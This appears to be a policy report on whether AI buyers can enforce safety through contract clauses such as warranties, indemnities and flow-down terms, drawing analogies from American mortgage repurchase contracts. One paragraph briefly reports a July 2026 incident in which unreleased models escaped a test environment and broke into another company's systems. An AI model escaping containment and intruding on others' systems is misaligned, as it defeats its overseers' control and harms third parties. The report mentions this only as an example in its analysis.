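# Can Buyers of AI Enforce Safety Standards on Model Developers Through Contracts?

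## The AI supply chain and the contract clauses that run through it

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from someone else. A hospital that wants software to write up doctors' notes, or a bank that wants to automate loan checks, will seldom train a large model of its own. It rents one, usually inside another company's product, under a contract that can include promises about safety. The company that trained the model (the model developer) might promise that it ran certain tests before release, or that errors will stay below some rate, and agree to pay if the promise proves false. Some researchers on AI governance expect buyers' demands to achieve some of what regulation would, because developers would take more care to win customers and avoid paying them. There are only a few years of AI contracts to test this on, but there are decades of American mortgage contracts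 that let buyers of home loans force a seller to take back a loan if what the seller had promised about it was untrue.

### From developer to patient

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model. A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft resells access to the model alongside its computing power. A software company rents the model through the cloud, adapts it to medical speech and sells the result to hospitals as a tool that writes a doctor's spoken notes into the patient's record. In this report, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product is a deployer, and the hospital is the enterprise buyer. (Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital would be the "deployer".) The hospital and patient could equally be a bank and a loan applicant.

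The developer has a contract with the cloud company, the cloud company with the software company, and the software company with the hospital. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and the patient has none with the developer, the cloud company or the software company. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so a promise the developer makes to the cloud company doesn't help the hospital unless a contract further down the chain repeats it.

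Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced real chains of this sort through more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations in them. One chain runs from OpenAI to Microsoft to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which got access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Many companies hold several roles at once, so the chains together look more like a web than a line. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, builds them into its own products and has invested more than $13 billion in the company. A reseller with that much invested in its supplier has some reason not to sue it, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on resellers to enforce promises.

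No one in the AI supply chain knows all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each participant knows. Developers know their model's limits and how it tends to fail, but not how people will use it. Deployers adapt the model for the settings where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically skilled than the developer. End users understand their own use best but may not know about faults that others found upstream. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) adds that a participant typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but not the full network.

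In theory, contracts could close the gap. The hospital could require the software company to pass on what it knows, and the software company could require the same of the developer. Reed and colleagues doubt that this works well in practice. Suppliers guard commercial secrets, and a buyer has to know what to ask for. Some risks are also invisible to every supplier because they appear only when two components are combined.

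*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one company's voice-to-text model to update patient records and another company's model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from those records. The voice-to-text company releases an update that improves overall performance but garbles a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis model then misjudges some patients' risk, doctors respond more slowly to dangerous cases, and several hospitals let their contracts for the sepsis model lapse. Patients suffer most, but the sepsis company also loses income because of a fault in a product it did not make, from a supplier it may never have heard of. The voice-to-text company may not know that anything went wrong.

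### How concentrated the market is

Buyers have to bargain for promises, so the number of sellers matters. Cen and colleagues counted recorded business ties between companies. Among the 1,204 companies with ties involving AI models, the most connected tenth held 84.6% of the ties; for chips and computing, the figure was 85.5%. Concentration has tended to rise even as more companies have joined. These figures count relationships rather than money, and the researchers think a measure based on revenue would probably show more concentration. The search began from 36 known model providers, so it best covers the companies closely connected to them.

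Cloud resale is easier to measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon held 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

For the models themselves, the available market-share figures come from venture capital firms, and they conflict. Andreessen Horowitz polled 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI at about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), and its *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* puts Anthropic at 32% of enterprise use, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Each firm is an investor in the company its survey ranked first. The surveys also differ in whom they asked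 and what they measured, and neither is recent by the standards of this market. In both, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take most of the business.

In their hospital study, Hopkins and colleagues expect this kind of concentration to produce non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, with little market pressure for fairer ones. Changing supplier can mean new training, new testing and rebuilt workflows. But according to Menlo, OpenAI's share fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% about eighteen months later, which suggests that at least some customers can leave. Hopkins and colleagues also acknowledge that large enterprise buyers have more influence over providers than small ones do.

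### The clauses

A handful of clause types do most of the work in the contracts between these companies. The sample wording below is invented.

| Clause | What it does | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | States a fact, true or false on the day the parties sign | "Developer has completed every safety test listed in Schedule A on the current version of the Model." |
| Outcome warranty | Promises how the product will perform, which the buyer can check by using it | "The Model will transcribe at least 98% of the drug names in the agreed test set correctly, and Developer will credit a tenth of the monthly fee for any month in which it does not." |
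| Process warranty | Promises how the seller makes or tests the product, which the buyer cannot see in the product | "Developer will test each new version for dangerous medical advice before release, and Customer may terminate if Developer fails to do so." |
| Indemnity | Covers the other party's losses, usually from claims by third parties | "Developer will pay any damages that Customer owes a patient because of an error in the Model's output." |
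| Repurchase | Makes the seller take the asset back if a representation or warranty about it was untrue | "If a statement in Schedule A proves untrue, Developer will take back the licence and repay its full price." |
| Sole remedy | Limits the buyer to one named remedy | "A refund of one month's fees is Customer's only remedy for inaccurate output." |
| Liability cap | Sets the most that a party can have to pay | "Developer's total liability will not exceed the fees Customer paid for the Model in the previous twelve months." |
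| Flow-down | Obliges a supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers | "Reseller will obtain from the developer of the Model every safety warranty that Reseller gives to Customer." |

The clauses interact, so a buyer who reads only the promises will misjudge what they are worth. An indemnity for patient claims is worth less if it is capped at twelve months' fees. A seller can also weaken a promise by adding "to Developer's knowledge", setting a short deadline for claims, or having a thinly funded subsidiary sign. "Warranty dilution" is a convenient name for all of these. Only the flow-down clause carries a promise across several links in the supply chain, and without it the hospital's protection ends with the software company.

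European law already pushes some companies towards written terms. The AI Act provides for agreements in which upstream suppliers give the makers of high-risk systems the information, technical access and other help they need. It also encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary template contract terms. The Office had not published any as of November 2026, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) advises buyers to seek audit rights, notice of material changes to the model, controls on subcontracting, remedies, and help with the transition when a contract ends. It adds that parties can divide tasks and liability but cannot contract out of the role that the Act gives them.

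### Handing back a loan, and handing back a model

The repurchase clause became famous in the mortgage market. American lenders often sell home loans soon after making them, either to a Wall Street firm or to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy most ordinary American mortgages. The buyer pools thousands of loans in a trust, which issues bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. Bonds that Wall Street firms issue without the backing of a government agency or government-sponsored company are called private-label securities. At each sale the seller makes promises about the loans, known as representations and warranties, for example that the borrower's income is what the file states or that the loan met the lender's own rules. Investors never meet the borrowers and cannot check thousands of files, and after selling a loan the lender no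 longer loses money if the borrower stops paying. The right to demand repurchase, or "put-back", addresses both problems. If a promise about a loan is untrue in a way that matters, the buyer can make the seller buy the loan back for roughly the balance still owed.

A loan suits this treatment because it is a separate thing with a number attached, unlike a model that runs as a service. The hospital uses up the service and cannot return last month's transcripts, which have already entered patients' records and guided their care. A software company that has trained the model further on its own data cannot separate out the developer's part and send it back. Hopkins and colleagues, in their model of the supply chain, compare the result to a blended soup, and the parts in a conventional supply chain to Lego bricks.

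The nearest AI equivalents of repurchase are these:

- a refund of fees already paid;
- a credit or discount against future fees;
- a rollback, in which the supplier restores an earlier version of the model;
- exit without penalty, in which the buyer stops using the service or declines to renew.

Hopkins and colleagues consider rollback, exit, refunds and discounts among the remedies that the sepsis company and the hospitals could ask for. A rollback stops the damage but doesn't compensate for it, and it is possible only if the supplier has kept the old version running. Exit is of little use to a buyer with no alternative supplier. They think refunds and discounts are likely where sellers compete, but that a supplier that controls the whole chain can more easily blame the hospital's set-up.

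The comparison with mortgages is weakest in how much of the loss the remedy covers. The repurchase price of a loan is close to the most its owner can lose on it, so requiring the seller to buy it back shifts nearly the whole loss to the seller. The fee for an AI service isn't tied to the harm the service can cause. If a hospital pays $40,000 a year for AI transcription and then loses a $4 million negligence claim over a garbled drug name, a full refund of that year's fee covers one per cent of the claim.

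### The hypothesis

The claim under examination is that deployers who face liability or regulation will demand safety promises from developers, and that developers will become safer to avoid paying.

The hypothesis starts from a sound enough premise, that regulators hold the users of AI to account for what it does. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority blamed a poorly understood model, rather than any human, for discriminating against benefit applicants, and how the country's data protection authority rejected that defence. Companies that build on someone else's model depend on upstream assurances about its behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this dependence as common for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closest to the full hypothesis. It argues that if the law made clearer who is responsible for AI risk,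 and if audits were informative, downstream businesses would have a financial reason to prefer audited models and developers would seek audits to win their business. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues similarly that purchasing standards shape demand and, through it, the products that companies develop. Both papers make arguments about incentives, and neither measures whether a developer changed its behaviour.

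This reasoning can fail in several ways. The deployer may not bear the loss. If it does, it may lack the bargaining power to get a promise from the developer, or it may get one and never find out that the developer broke it. The developer may find it cheaper to pay than to take precautions, or may respond by raising prices and weakening its warranties. The law may also bypass the contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to the makers of defective components and software.

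A promise can work in three ways. Compensation means that the injured party is paid after the harm. Deterrence means that the developer takes more care beforehand because it expects a payout larger than the cost of that care. Information means that the buyer's questions lead the developer to disclose facts about the model that it would otherwise have kept to itself, whether or not anyone ever pays. The hypothesis is only about deterrence, and the other two effects can occur without it. There is modest evidence for the information effect. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores companies on what they disclose, reports that some developers said they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they share much more with customers than with the public, which helps only the customers.

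"Safety" also covers several kinds of harm, and buyers have much more reason to care about some than others. Harm to the buyer's own operations, such as an outage or a corrupted database, falls directly on the buyer, who will notice it. Harm to the buyer's customers, such as the patient with undetected sepsis, affects the buyer through lawsuits, regulators and lost reputation, so the buyer's interest in preventing it depends on how strong those pressures are. Large-scale harm to people outside the supply chain may never affect the buyer. Reed and colleagues give a financial example, in which many firms' AI agents, built on similar models, make the same trades at once and destabilise a market. No single customer would have much reason to pay for a warranty against that.

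An incident in July 2026, though limited in scale, shows that AI models can cause harm outside any sales contract. According to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet sold those models to anybody, so a warranty about how a released model performs would not have covered the incident. A process warranty about how OpenAI contains models during testing might have, if a customer had asked for one. Even a process warranty cannot reach developers without customers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as not prioritising the release of its models.

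## When a warranty makes a seller more careful: the economic theory

A warranty can make a seller more careful because the seller can usually prevent a fault more cheaply than the buyer can. A lender can ask for payslips before it lends, and a developer can test its model before release. McCoy and Wachter, in *Representations and Warranties* (2017), give this as the reason mortgage contracts hold the seller responsible for the quality of the loans. How much more careful the seller becomes depends on how much it expects to pay.

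### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a developer has given a software company a safety warranty and is deciding whether to spend C on a precaution, such as an extra round of testing. The precaution lowers the probability of a breach by Δp, and a breach costs the software company L. If the developer had to pay L after every breach, the precaution would save it Δp × L on average, so it would take the precaution if C were less than Δp × L. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines efficient care on the same basis, as the level that minimizes the sum of the cost of care and expected accident losses.

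A real developer expects to pay less than L. The buyer might not notice the breach, might fail to prove it, or might not think a claim worth the trouble, so let q be the chance that the buyer detects, proves and claims. The developer might have gone bankrupt, so let s be the chance that it can still pay. Payment comes T years later, and at an annual interest rate r a dollar due in T years is worth e^(−rT) dollars today. If the contract has a liability cap K, the developer pays L or K, whichever is smaller. It therefore takes the precaution only if

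C < Δp × q × s × e^(−rT) × min(L, K)

Suppose the precaution cuts the probability of a breach by five percentage points, and a breach would cause a $50 million loss. The buyer's claim succeeds one time in five, the developer has an 80% chance of being able to pay, payment takes four years, and the interest rate is 10%.

| Enforcement | Calculation | Most the developer would spend on care |
|---|---|---|
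| Perfect | 0.05 × $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Imperfect, no cap | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.67 × $50 million | about $268,000 |
| Imperfect, $2 million cap | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.67 × $2 million | about $10,700 |

The developer would skip a $1 million precaution in both of the lower rows, even though it would prevent $2.5 million of expected loss. Because the terms are multiplied together, increasing one has little effect while another stays small. For example, doubling the buyer's chance of success under the $2 million cap raises the last figure only to about $21,000.

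The formula leaves out the developer's other reasons for care, such as lost customers and regulators' fines, which may matter more than the contract. It also assumes that the people who decide how much care to take will still be at the company when claims arrive. McCoy and Wachter point out that many mortgage claims came after the people responsible had left, so delay can weaken deterrence by more than the interest rate implies.

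Although q and s look interchangeable in the formula, higher damages can make up only for a low q. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call a seller that never faces a claim a "disappearing defendant" and one that cannot pay "judgment proof". If only one claim in five succeeds, damages of five times the loss restore the incentive. But higher damages don't change the incentive of a seller that has no more money to pay them. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. People and companies that cannot pay in full also take on too many risky projects, as when a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Even when q is the problem, contracting parties cannot freely set damages at a multiple of the loss, because courts treat an agreed payment that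 is bound to exceed the buyer's loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

### One defect, a thousand customers

A fault in an AI model can reach every customer at once. Suppose one defect costs each of 1,000 customers $50 million, and a fifth of them succeed with a claim. If the developer could pay every claim in full, the warranties together would give it reason to spend $268 million on care. But the 200 successful claims would total $10 billion, and a developer with $1 billion could pay only ten cents on the dollar. That in effect cuts s from 0.8 to 0.08, and the spending the warranties justify falls to $26.8 million. This is still a hundred times the figure for one customer, because a single precaution protects all of them, but it is about 1% of the $2.5 billion in expected losses that the precaution would prevent.

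Caps matter less in this case. At $2 million each, the 200 claims total $400 million, which the developer can afford, and the warranties justify $10.7 million of care. The cap cuts the incentive by 60% with a thousand customers, compared with 96% with one, because the developer could never have paid most of the uncapped claims. Customers worried about a widespread defect therefore need to ask what money is available to pay claims, as well as what the cap is.

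### Promises about results and promises about method

Lewis and Schwartz (2020), in *Unenforceable Securitization Contracts*, argue that mortgage warranties failed because buyers could not prove a breach at a sensible cost. In the terms used above, q was close to zero. Their argument has six steps:

1. A seller of goods usually gives an outcome warranty. If a washing machine does not wash, the buyer can see the breach.
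2. The local banks that sold mortgages gave a process warranty, a promise that they had made each loan according to good underwriting practice (the accepted methods for checking that a borrower can repay).
3. A carefully made loan and a carelessly made one look the same on paper. To prove a breach, the buyer had to reconstruct how the bank had made the loan.
4. A buyer of identical goods can test a sample and extrapolate the loss to the rest. Loans differ in size and in how much the borrower repaid before defaulting, so the buyer had to prove damages loan by loan.
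5. Proof therefore cost the first buyer too much. That buyer sold the loans on with the same promises attached, and each later buyer was in a worse position to check them.
6. Nobody enforced the promises as written. The local banks had expected this and screened borrowers less.

In an earlier draft, *Contract Law with Multi-Unit Sales* (2017), Lewis and Schwartz call steps three and four the "large number problem". A trust might have bought 10,000 mortgages in one bundle. Even if it was sure the bank had been careless in general, it had to show which loans the carelessness had damaged, and by how much.

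Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, rejects the claim about cost. In *Representations & Warranties, Fraud, and Risk Shifting* (2024), he points out that many promises about a house's value are promises about the appraisal procedure, and a buyer can easily check whether the appraiser followed it. A loan typically carries many promises, and the buyer needs to prove only one breach. He argues that the buyer doesn't have to show that the breach caused the borrower to default, only that the promise was untrue when the seller sold the loan. If checking every file still costs too much, courts could let the buyer check a sample, though some have refused. Both men have worked on such cases, Alan Schwartz as a consultant to trusts suing banks and Steven Schwarcz as a consultant and expert witness.

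Schwarcz argues persuasively that the contracts were less hopeless than Lewis and Schwartz suggest. Lewis and Schwartz's statement that no one enforced them is too strong if it covers the years after the crash, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recovered billions of dollars. But deterrence depends on what lenders expected when they made the loans, and McCoy and Wachter agree that there was virtually no enforcement during the boom. It is harder to establish that weak enforcement caused careless screening. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) explain the crisis mainly by a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. A lender who believed this had little reason to screen borrowers carefully, whatever the contract said, because the lender expected the house to cover the debt if the borrower defaulted.

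One promise in the contracts supports the distinction between outcomes and processes. Alongside the promises about underwriting, sellers typically promised that the borrower would make the first three monthly payments on time. Payment records show whether this outcome warranty held. According to McCoy and Wachter, breaches of it were among the easiest to prove, and the credit-rating firm Fitch called such early defaults the "root cause" of the first repurchase demands as the market turned.

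In theory, process warranties have one advantage over outcome warranties, which is that a developer can avoid all liability by following the promised process. Suppose harm has an 8% chance of occurring without a precaution and a 3% chance with it. Under an outcome warranty, a careful developer still pays in the 3% of cases where harm occurs anyway, so the precaution lowers its chance of paying by five percentage points. Under a process warranty that requires the precaution, taking it lowers that chance by all eight. Shavell finds the same difference between strict liability and negligence, and shows that it matters most for a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. On these numbers, the process warranty deters better if buyers are more than five-eighths as likely to prove a breach of it as a breach of the outcome warranty. Lewis and Schwartz argue that, for mortgages,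 buyers were far less likely than that to prove a breach of a process warranty.

### One model, many deployments

A breach of a process warranty may be easier for buyers to prove against an AI developer than against a bank. The bank made each loan separately and might have been careful with one and careless with the next, whereas the developer trains one model and serves it to every customer. If the developer promised to test a version for dangerous medical advice and did not, it broke that promise to every customer who received both the promise and that version. One whistleblower, audit or court finding could supply the proof for all of them, and they could share the cost of obtaining it.

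Shared proof increases deterrence only until claims exhaust the developer's assets. In the example with 1,000 customers and no caps, a fifth of the claims is enough to exhaust the $1 billion, so proving all of them would add no deterrence. With the $2 million caps, however, certainty of proof would raise the justified spending on care from $10.7 million to $26.8 million.

Two hospitals might use the same model with different instructions, safety filters and amounts of human checking, and only one might suffer harm. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which studies how companies can document losses that involve AI, warns that a customer may be unable to show which model, configuration and safety layer were running when the loss happened. Suppliers change their models over time, and customers typically cannot see the model's weights, its training data or the state of its internal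 safety filters. A hospital could therefore prove that the developer skipped a test but fail to prove that skipping it contributed to a patient's harm. With a fixed refund for each breach, the hospital would not have to prove that connection, but the payment would no longer depend on the harm.

Lewis and Schwartz discuss other ways to write mortgage contracts, each with a rough equivalent in AI. Buyers could insist on one number that anyone can check, such as a minimum credit score for every borrower. The AI equivalent would be a minimum score on a public safety test. Such a rule is cheap to enforce but ignores everything the number does not measure, including what the seller knows about the particular case. Alternatively, the parties could treat the whole bundle of loans as one product and require the seller to buy it all back if its value fell far enough. For a model, the trigger could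 be the rate of serious failures across all customers. In both markets, however, it is hard to separate the seller's carelessness from events outside its control, such as a fall in house prices or a new kind of attack on AI systems. Lewis and Schwartz also doubt whether courts would enforce a full buy-back when only part of the bundle was faulty, since it might count as a penalty.

A third approach is to shift the burden of proof to the seller. Once the buyer has shown breaches in a material number of loans, the seller would have to buy back every remaining loan it could not show to be sound. This suits AI well in principle, because the developer holds the test records. Lewis and Schwartz found little legal authority for courts to impose this shift at a buyer's request, and they leave open whether courts would enforce it if the contract required it.

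When several suppliers have contributed to a product, working out who was at fault is expensive. Lewis and Schwartz (2017) present an unfinished formal model in a later version of *Contract Law with Multi-Unit Sales*. They assume that the cost of repairing a failed asset rises with the number of parties among whom a court must divide the blame. It is cheaper for every party to agree on a contribution in advance and pay it whenever the product fails, whoever caused the failure. A developer, a cloud company and a software company could do this for a medical transcription tool. The scheme requires that everyone can observe the failure and that every party has the capital to pay. Lewis and Schwartz think parties fall back on claims for individual loans because they lack capital.

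### Lemons and signals

Besides making a given seller more careful, a warranty might help buyers choose between sellers. In a 1970 paper on "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and half are careless. A careful developer's model is worth $100,000 a year to a customer, and a careless developer's is worth $40,000. Customers who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $70,000. If careful developers need $80,000 to cover their costs, they leave the market, and customers end up paying $40,000 for a careless developer's model.

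A warranty can let customers tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a developer promises to pay $1 million after a serious failure, and the yearly chance of one is 1% for a careful developer and 8% for a careless one. The promise costs the careful developer an average of $10,000 a year and the careless one $80,000. If offering the warranty lets a developer charge $60,000 more a year, only careful developers gain by offering it, so customers can trust it as a sign of care.

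That result assumes perfect enforcement. With the values of q, s and delay used earlier, the expected cost falls to about $1,070 for the careful developer and $8,580 for the careless one. Both now offer the warranty, so it no longer distinguishes them. A warranty therefore needs much the same enforcement to work as a signal as it does to work as a deterrent.

*Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative industries, treats willingness to indemnify customers against copyright claims as the clearest sign that a company obtained the right permissions for its training data. This inference has some merit, because a company that knew it had copied unlawfully would be reckless to promise unlimited cover. But a very rich company might offer the same indemnity because it expects few claims and can afford to fight them.

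Mortgage investors kept buying even though they could not verify how carefully lenders had screened borrowers, as Foote and colleagues observe in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Subprime Crisis*. If the lemons theory were the full explanation, the market should have collapsed early. McCoy and Wachter think investors kept buying partly because they trusted the warranties. Rating agencies even advertised their review of the warranties in each deal as a reason to trust their ratings. A warranty that nobody enforces can therefore be worse than none, because it reassures buyers who would otherwise be wary.

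If buyers could see how safe a model was, they might not need a warranty. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing companies. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, then each company negotiates a fee with it and decides how much to spend on further safety training. Only the companies lose money from accidents, but the developer still invests in safety because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. When Tsoy extends the analysis to make the developer liable for accidents, the results are similar, since the developer can pass the cost of liability on through the fee. This seriously challenges the idea that shifting liability to developers will by itself produce safer models. However, the result depends on customers knowing what the developer has spent on safety before they agree on a price, and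 process warranties exist because customers usually don't know this.

### Careless buyers

A warranty also insures the buyer, and insured people tend to take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. A hospital with full cover for garbled drug names has less reason to make its doctors read the notes before signing them, because someone else will pay for the errors. Companies in Tsoy's model also cut their own safety spending as the developer's rises, but they do so because the product is safer, and total safety never falls.

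One remedy is to make the cover depend on the buyer's behaviour. OpenAI's indemnity for the output of its business products excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features, according to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026). The condition protects OpenAI from careless customers, but it also gives OpenAI grounds to dispute claims, which lowers q.

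Another remedy is to leave the buyer with part of the loss. Shavell shows that when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, those customers buy only partial cover, and so keep some reason to avoid accidents. On this view, a liability cap can serve a legitimate purpose by keeping the buyer careful. But a $2 million cap on a $50 million loss leaves the buyer with 96% of it, far more than is needed to keep the buyer careful, and removes nearly all of the developer's financial incentive to prevent the loss.

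Partial compensation can also leave prevention to the party that must spend more on it. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) studies accidents that either side could prevent alone. Suppose a developer could fix a fault for $100,000, while a hospital could guard against it for $300,000 by hiring people to check every note. With full compensation, the hospital has no reason to hire anyone, so prevention falls to the developer. Under a low cap, a hospital that expects the developer to do nothing will hire the checkers, and the developer, seeing this, has no reason to fix the fault. Prevention then costs three times as much as it needs to.

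### Who pays for checking

Somebody has to check whether the developer kept its promise. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and would be worth $10,000 to each of 1,000 customers. Together they would gain $10 million, but no customer will pay $500,000 for a benefit of $10,000, and each would rather wait for another to commission the audit. The problem is worst when every customer uses the same model, because an audit that one pays for benefits them all. Bargaining has the same problem, because when a software company spends months negotiating for better testing, its competitors get the safer model too.

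Schwarcz makes the same point about mortgage investors. Checking the loans would be inefficient for each investor with a small stake, but it makes sense for an insurer that guarantees nearly all of the investors' risk and can examine a statistical sample. In the AI market, a large cloud reseller or a government buying on behalf of many departments might have enough at stake to pay for its own audit. Smaller customers would have to pool their money or rely on someone else's audit.

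Tsoy finds a related gap even though buyers in the model can see everything. The developer negotiates with each company separately and collects only part of the benefit from its safety spending. It collects half when it charges subscription fees and bargaining power is equal. It may therefore spend less on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. The companies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they don't do so because each negotiates separately.

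### Harm to people outside the contract

In the formula, L is only the buyer's loss. If a fault harms only people outside the contract, L is zero, and a warranty gives the seller no reason to prevent it.

Scholars disagree about how much harm to outsiders matters for mortgages. Schwarcz considers it too remote to justify interfering with the contracts. Lewis and Schwartz, in their formal model, compare each loan dispute to a ton of pollution, because widespread defaults lower house prices and damage confidence for everyone. AI can harm outsiders much more directly. For example, a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing emails injures people who have never dealt with the developer or its customers.

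The best reply is that liability law can make the buyer pay for harm to outsiders. If a court can order a deployer to compensate an injured stranger, the deployer's L includes those damages, and it has a reason to seek an indemnity or a safer model. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) gives the example of a car with built-in AI software. The software supplier may exclude its liability in its contract with the car maker, but the car maker probably cannot impose that exclusion on the car's buyer. The car maker would then have to meet the claim itself, which gives it a reason to bargain harder with its supplier. ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, expects that companies may have to reflect the EU's wider product liability rules in their contracts with upstream suppliers.

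The pressure weakens as it moves up the chain, because the stranger has to win against the deployer and the deployer then has to recover from the developer. If the stranger wins 30% of the time and the deployer then recovers 50% of the time, the developer pays in 15% of cases. The deployer's wealth also limits the pressure. A company with $1 million in assets treats a $50 million liability as a $1 million one, and will not pay for an indemnity that covers much more than that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the general lesson from accident law that when several parties could each reduce a risk, any party the rules leave without exposure will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

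Pressure on deployers alone might even make developers less careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer and the companies that adapt its technology. With no regulation, the developer invests in safety because it gets a share of the revenue, and a safer product earns more. If a regulator sets a modest safety minimum for the adapting companies, the developer can spend less on safety, knowing that they must make up the difference. In one numerical example with three adapting companies, the minimum lowered the final safety of two of their products. Adding a minimum for the developer removed the effect. The model concerns safety standards rather than damages, but a developer could reason the same way about deployers who face lawsuits. Tsoy, who models competition between deployers directly, finds no such backfiring effect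 and attributes the difference to the simpler assumptions in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors that more safety training would reduce, not catastrophic risks.

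## What mortgage sellers promised, and how often it was untrue

A loan sale agreement from the American mortgage boom typically contained more than 50 representations, warranties and covenants (promises to do or not to do something), according to McCoy and Wachter. Many covered routine matters, such as whether the owner had paid the property taxes and insured the house against floods. Most disputes turned on a handful of them:

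- The loan matched its description, including the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower would live there.
- The borrower was not behind on payments and would make the first three on time.
- Nobody had committed fraud or misrepresented anything in connection with the loan.
- The loan complied with the law, including the laws against predatory lending.
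- The loan met the underwriting standards named in the contract.

Some buyers also demanded repurchase because of inflated appraisals, the valuations that lenders order before they lend against a house.

A seller could break these promises without lying or being careless. If a borrower forged a payslip so well that no lender could have spotted it, the seller had still broken its promise that the loan was free of fraud. Under the usual wording, an inaccurate statement was a breach even if the seller could not have known the truth. The buyer had to show only that the inaccuracy materially harmed the value of the loan or the buyer's interest in it. The seller then had 90 days to fix the problem before the buyer could make it buy the loan back at the purchase price. That was the buyer's only remedy, but the buyer did not have to wait for the borrower to default. McCoy and Wachter add that, in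 practice, buyers tended to ignore small errors until a borrower stopped paying.

### Standard terms and negotiated terms

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used standard terms, which were generally stronger than those in private-label deals. The standard wording also made the promises cheaper to enforce, because a court's reading of a clause in one case helped settle later cases. The two companies could also threaten to end a lender's right to sell them loans.

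The wording of the promises in private-label deals varied, sometimes a great deal, because the parties negotiated each contract. Deutsch (2011), then head of the American Securitization Forum, a trade group for issuers and investors, told Congress that deals differed in their loans and in how much risk investors would accept, so some promises were irrelevant or not worth the price in some deals. He added that investors often complained they could not compare one issuer's promises with another's. An investor who cannot see that a promise is weaker than usual won't ask for a discount, so the seller loses little by weakening it.

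The contrast suggests that a large buyer with standard terms gets better promises than many buyers negotiating separately. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may have gotten better terms partly because they mostly bought safer loans, which cost a lender less to stand behind.

### How the promises weakened

A lender that promises there was no fraud "to the best of its knowledge" can shift the risk of the forged payslip to the buyer, who then has to prove what the lender knew. Kelbaugh and Forster warned in *Moody's Criteria for Evaluating Representations and Warranties*, which the credit-rating firm published in November 2008, that such a qualifier "materially diminishes" the protection. They set out a baseline of promises that a deal should contain, and a shorter minimum set for deals that would probably not earn an investment-grade rating. In the baseline, the lender promises that no one committed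 fraud. In the minimum set, it promises that it committed none itself and that, as far as it knows, no one else did.

Moody's considered the baseline stronger than the promises in most earlier deals. It added checks on appraisers' independence and on borrowers' incomes, for example. But some of its terms were narrower than those that McCoy and Wachter describe as typical before the crash:

| Subject | Typical promise before the crash | Moody's baseline in 2008 |
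|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | The borrower lives in the house | The lender considered evidence, such as the distance to the borrower's work, in judging whether the claim was reasonable |
| Early default | The borrower will make the first three payments on time | The lender will buy back a recent loan if the borrower makes neither of the first two payments due after the sale to the trust |
| Fraud | Nobody committed fraud, with no time limit in many contracts | Nobody committed fraud, but cover for fraud by the borrower alone may expire, in some cases after 18 months |

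The change in the occupancy promise matters most for the comparison with AI. The older promise was a statement of fact that anyone could check against public records, while the newer one is a process warranty, which a buyer can check only from the lender's files. An AI developer would make the same change by replacing "the model does not give dangerous medical advice" with "we tested the model for dangerous medical advice". The fraud promise would still cover a borrower who lied about living in the house, but possibly for only 18 months. Moody's made that time limit conditional on an independent firm examining any loan that became seriously delinquent in the first 18 months.

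Before the crash, many contracts set no time limit on repurchase demands. McCoy and Wachter cite research that found demands made between 2011 and 2014 on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had packaged as far back as 1985. Sellers wanted an end date, and the two companies later released lenders from many of their promises after 36 months of on-time payments.

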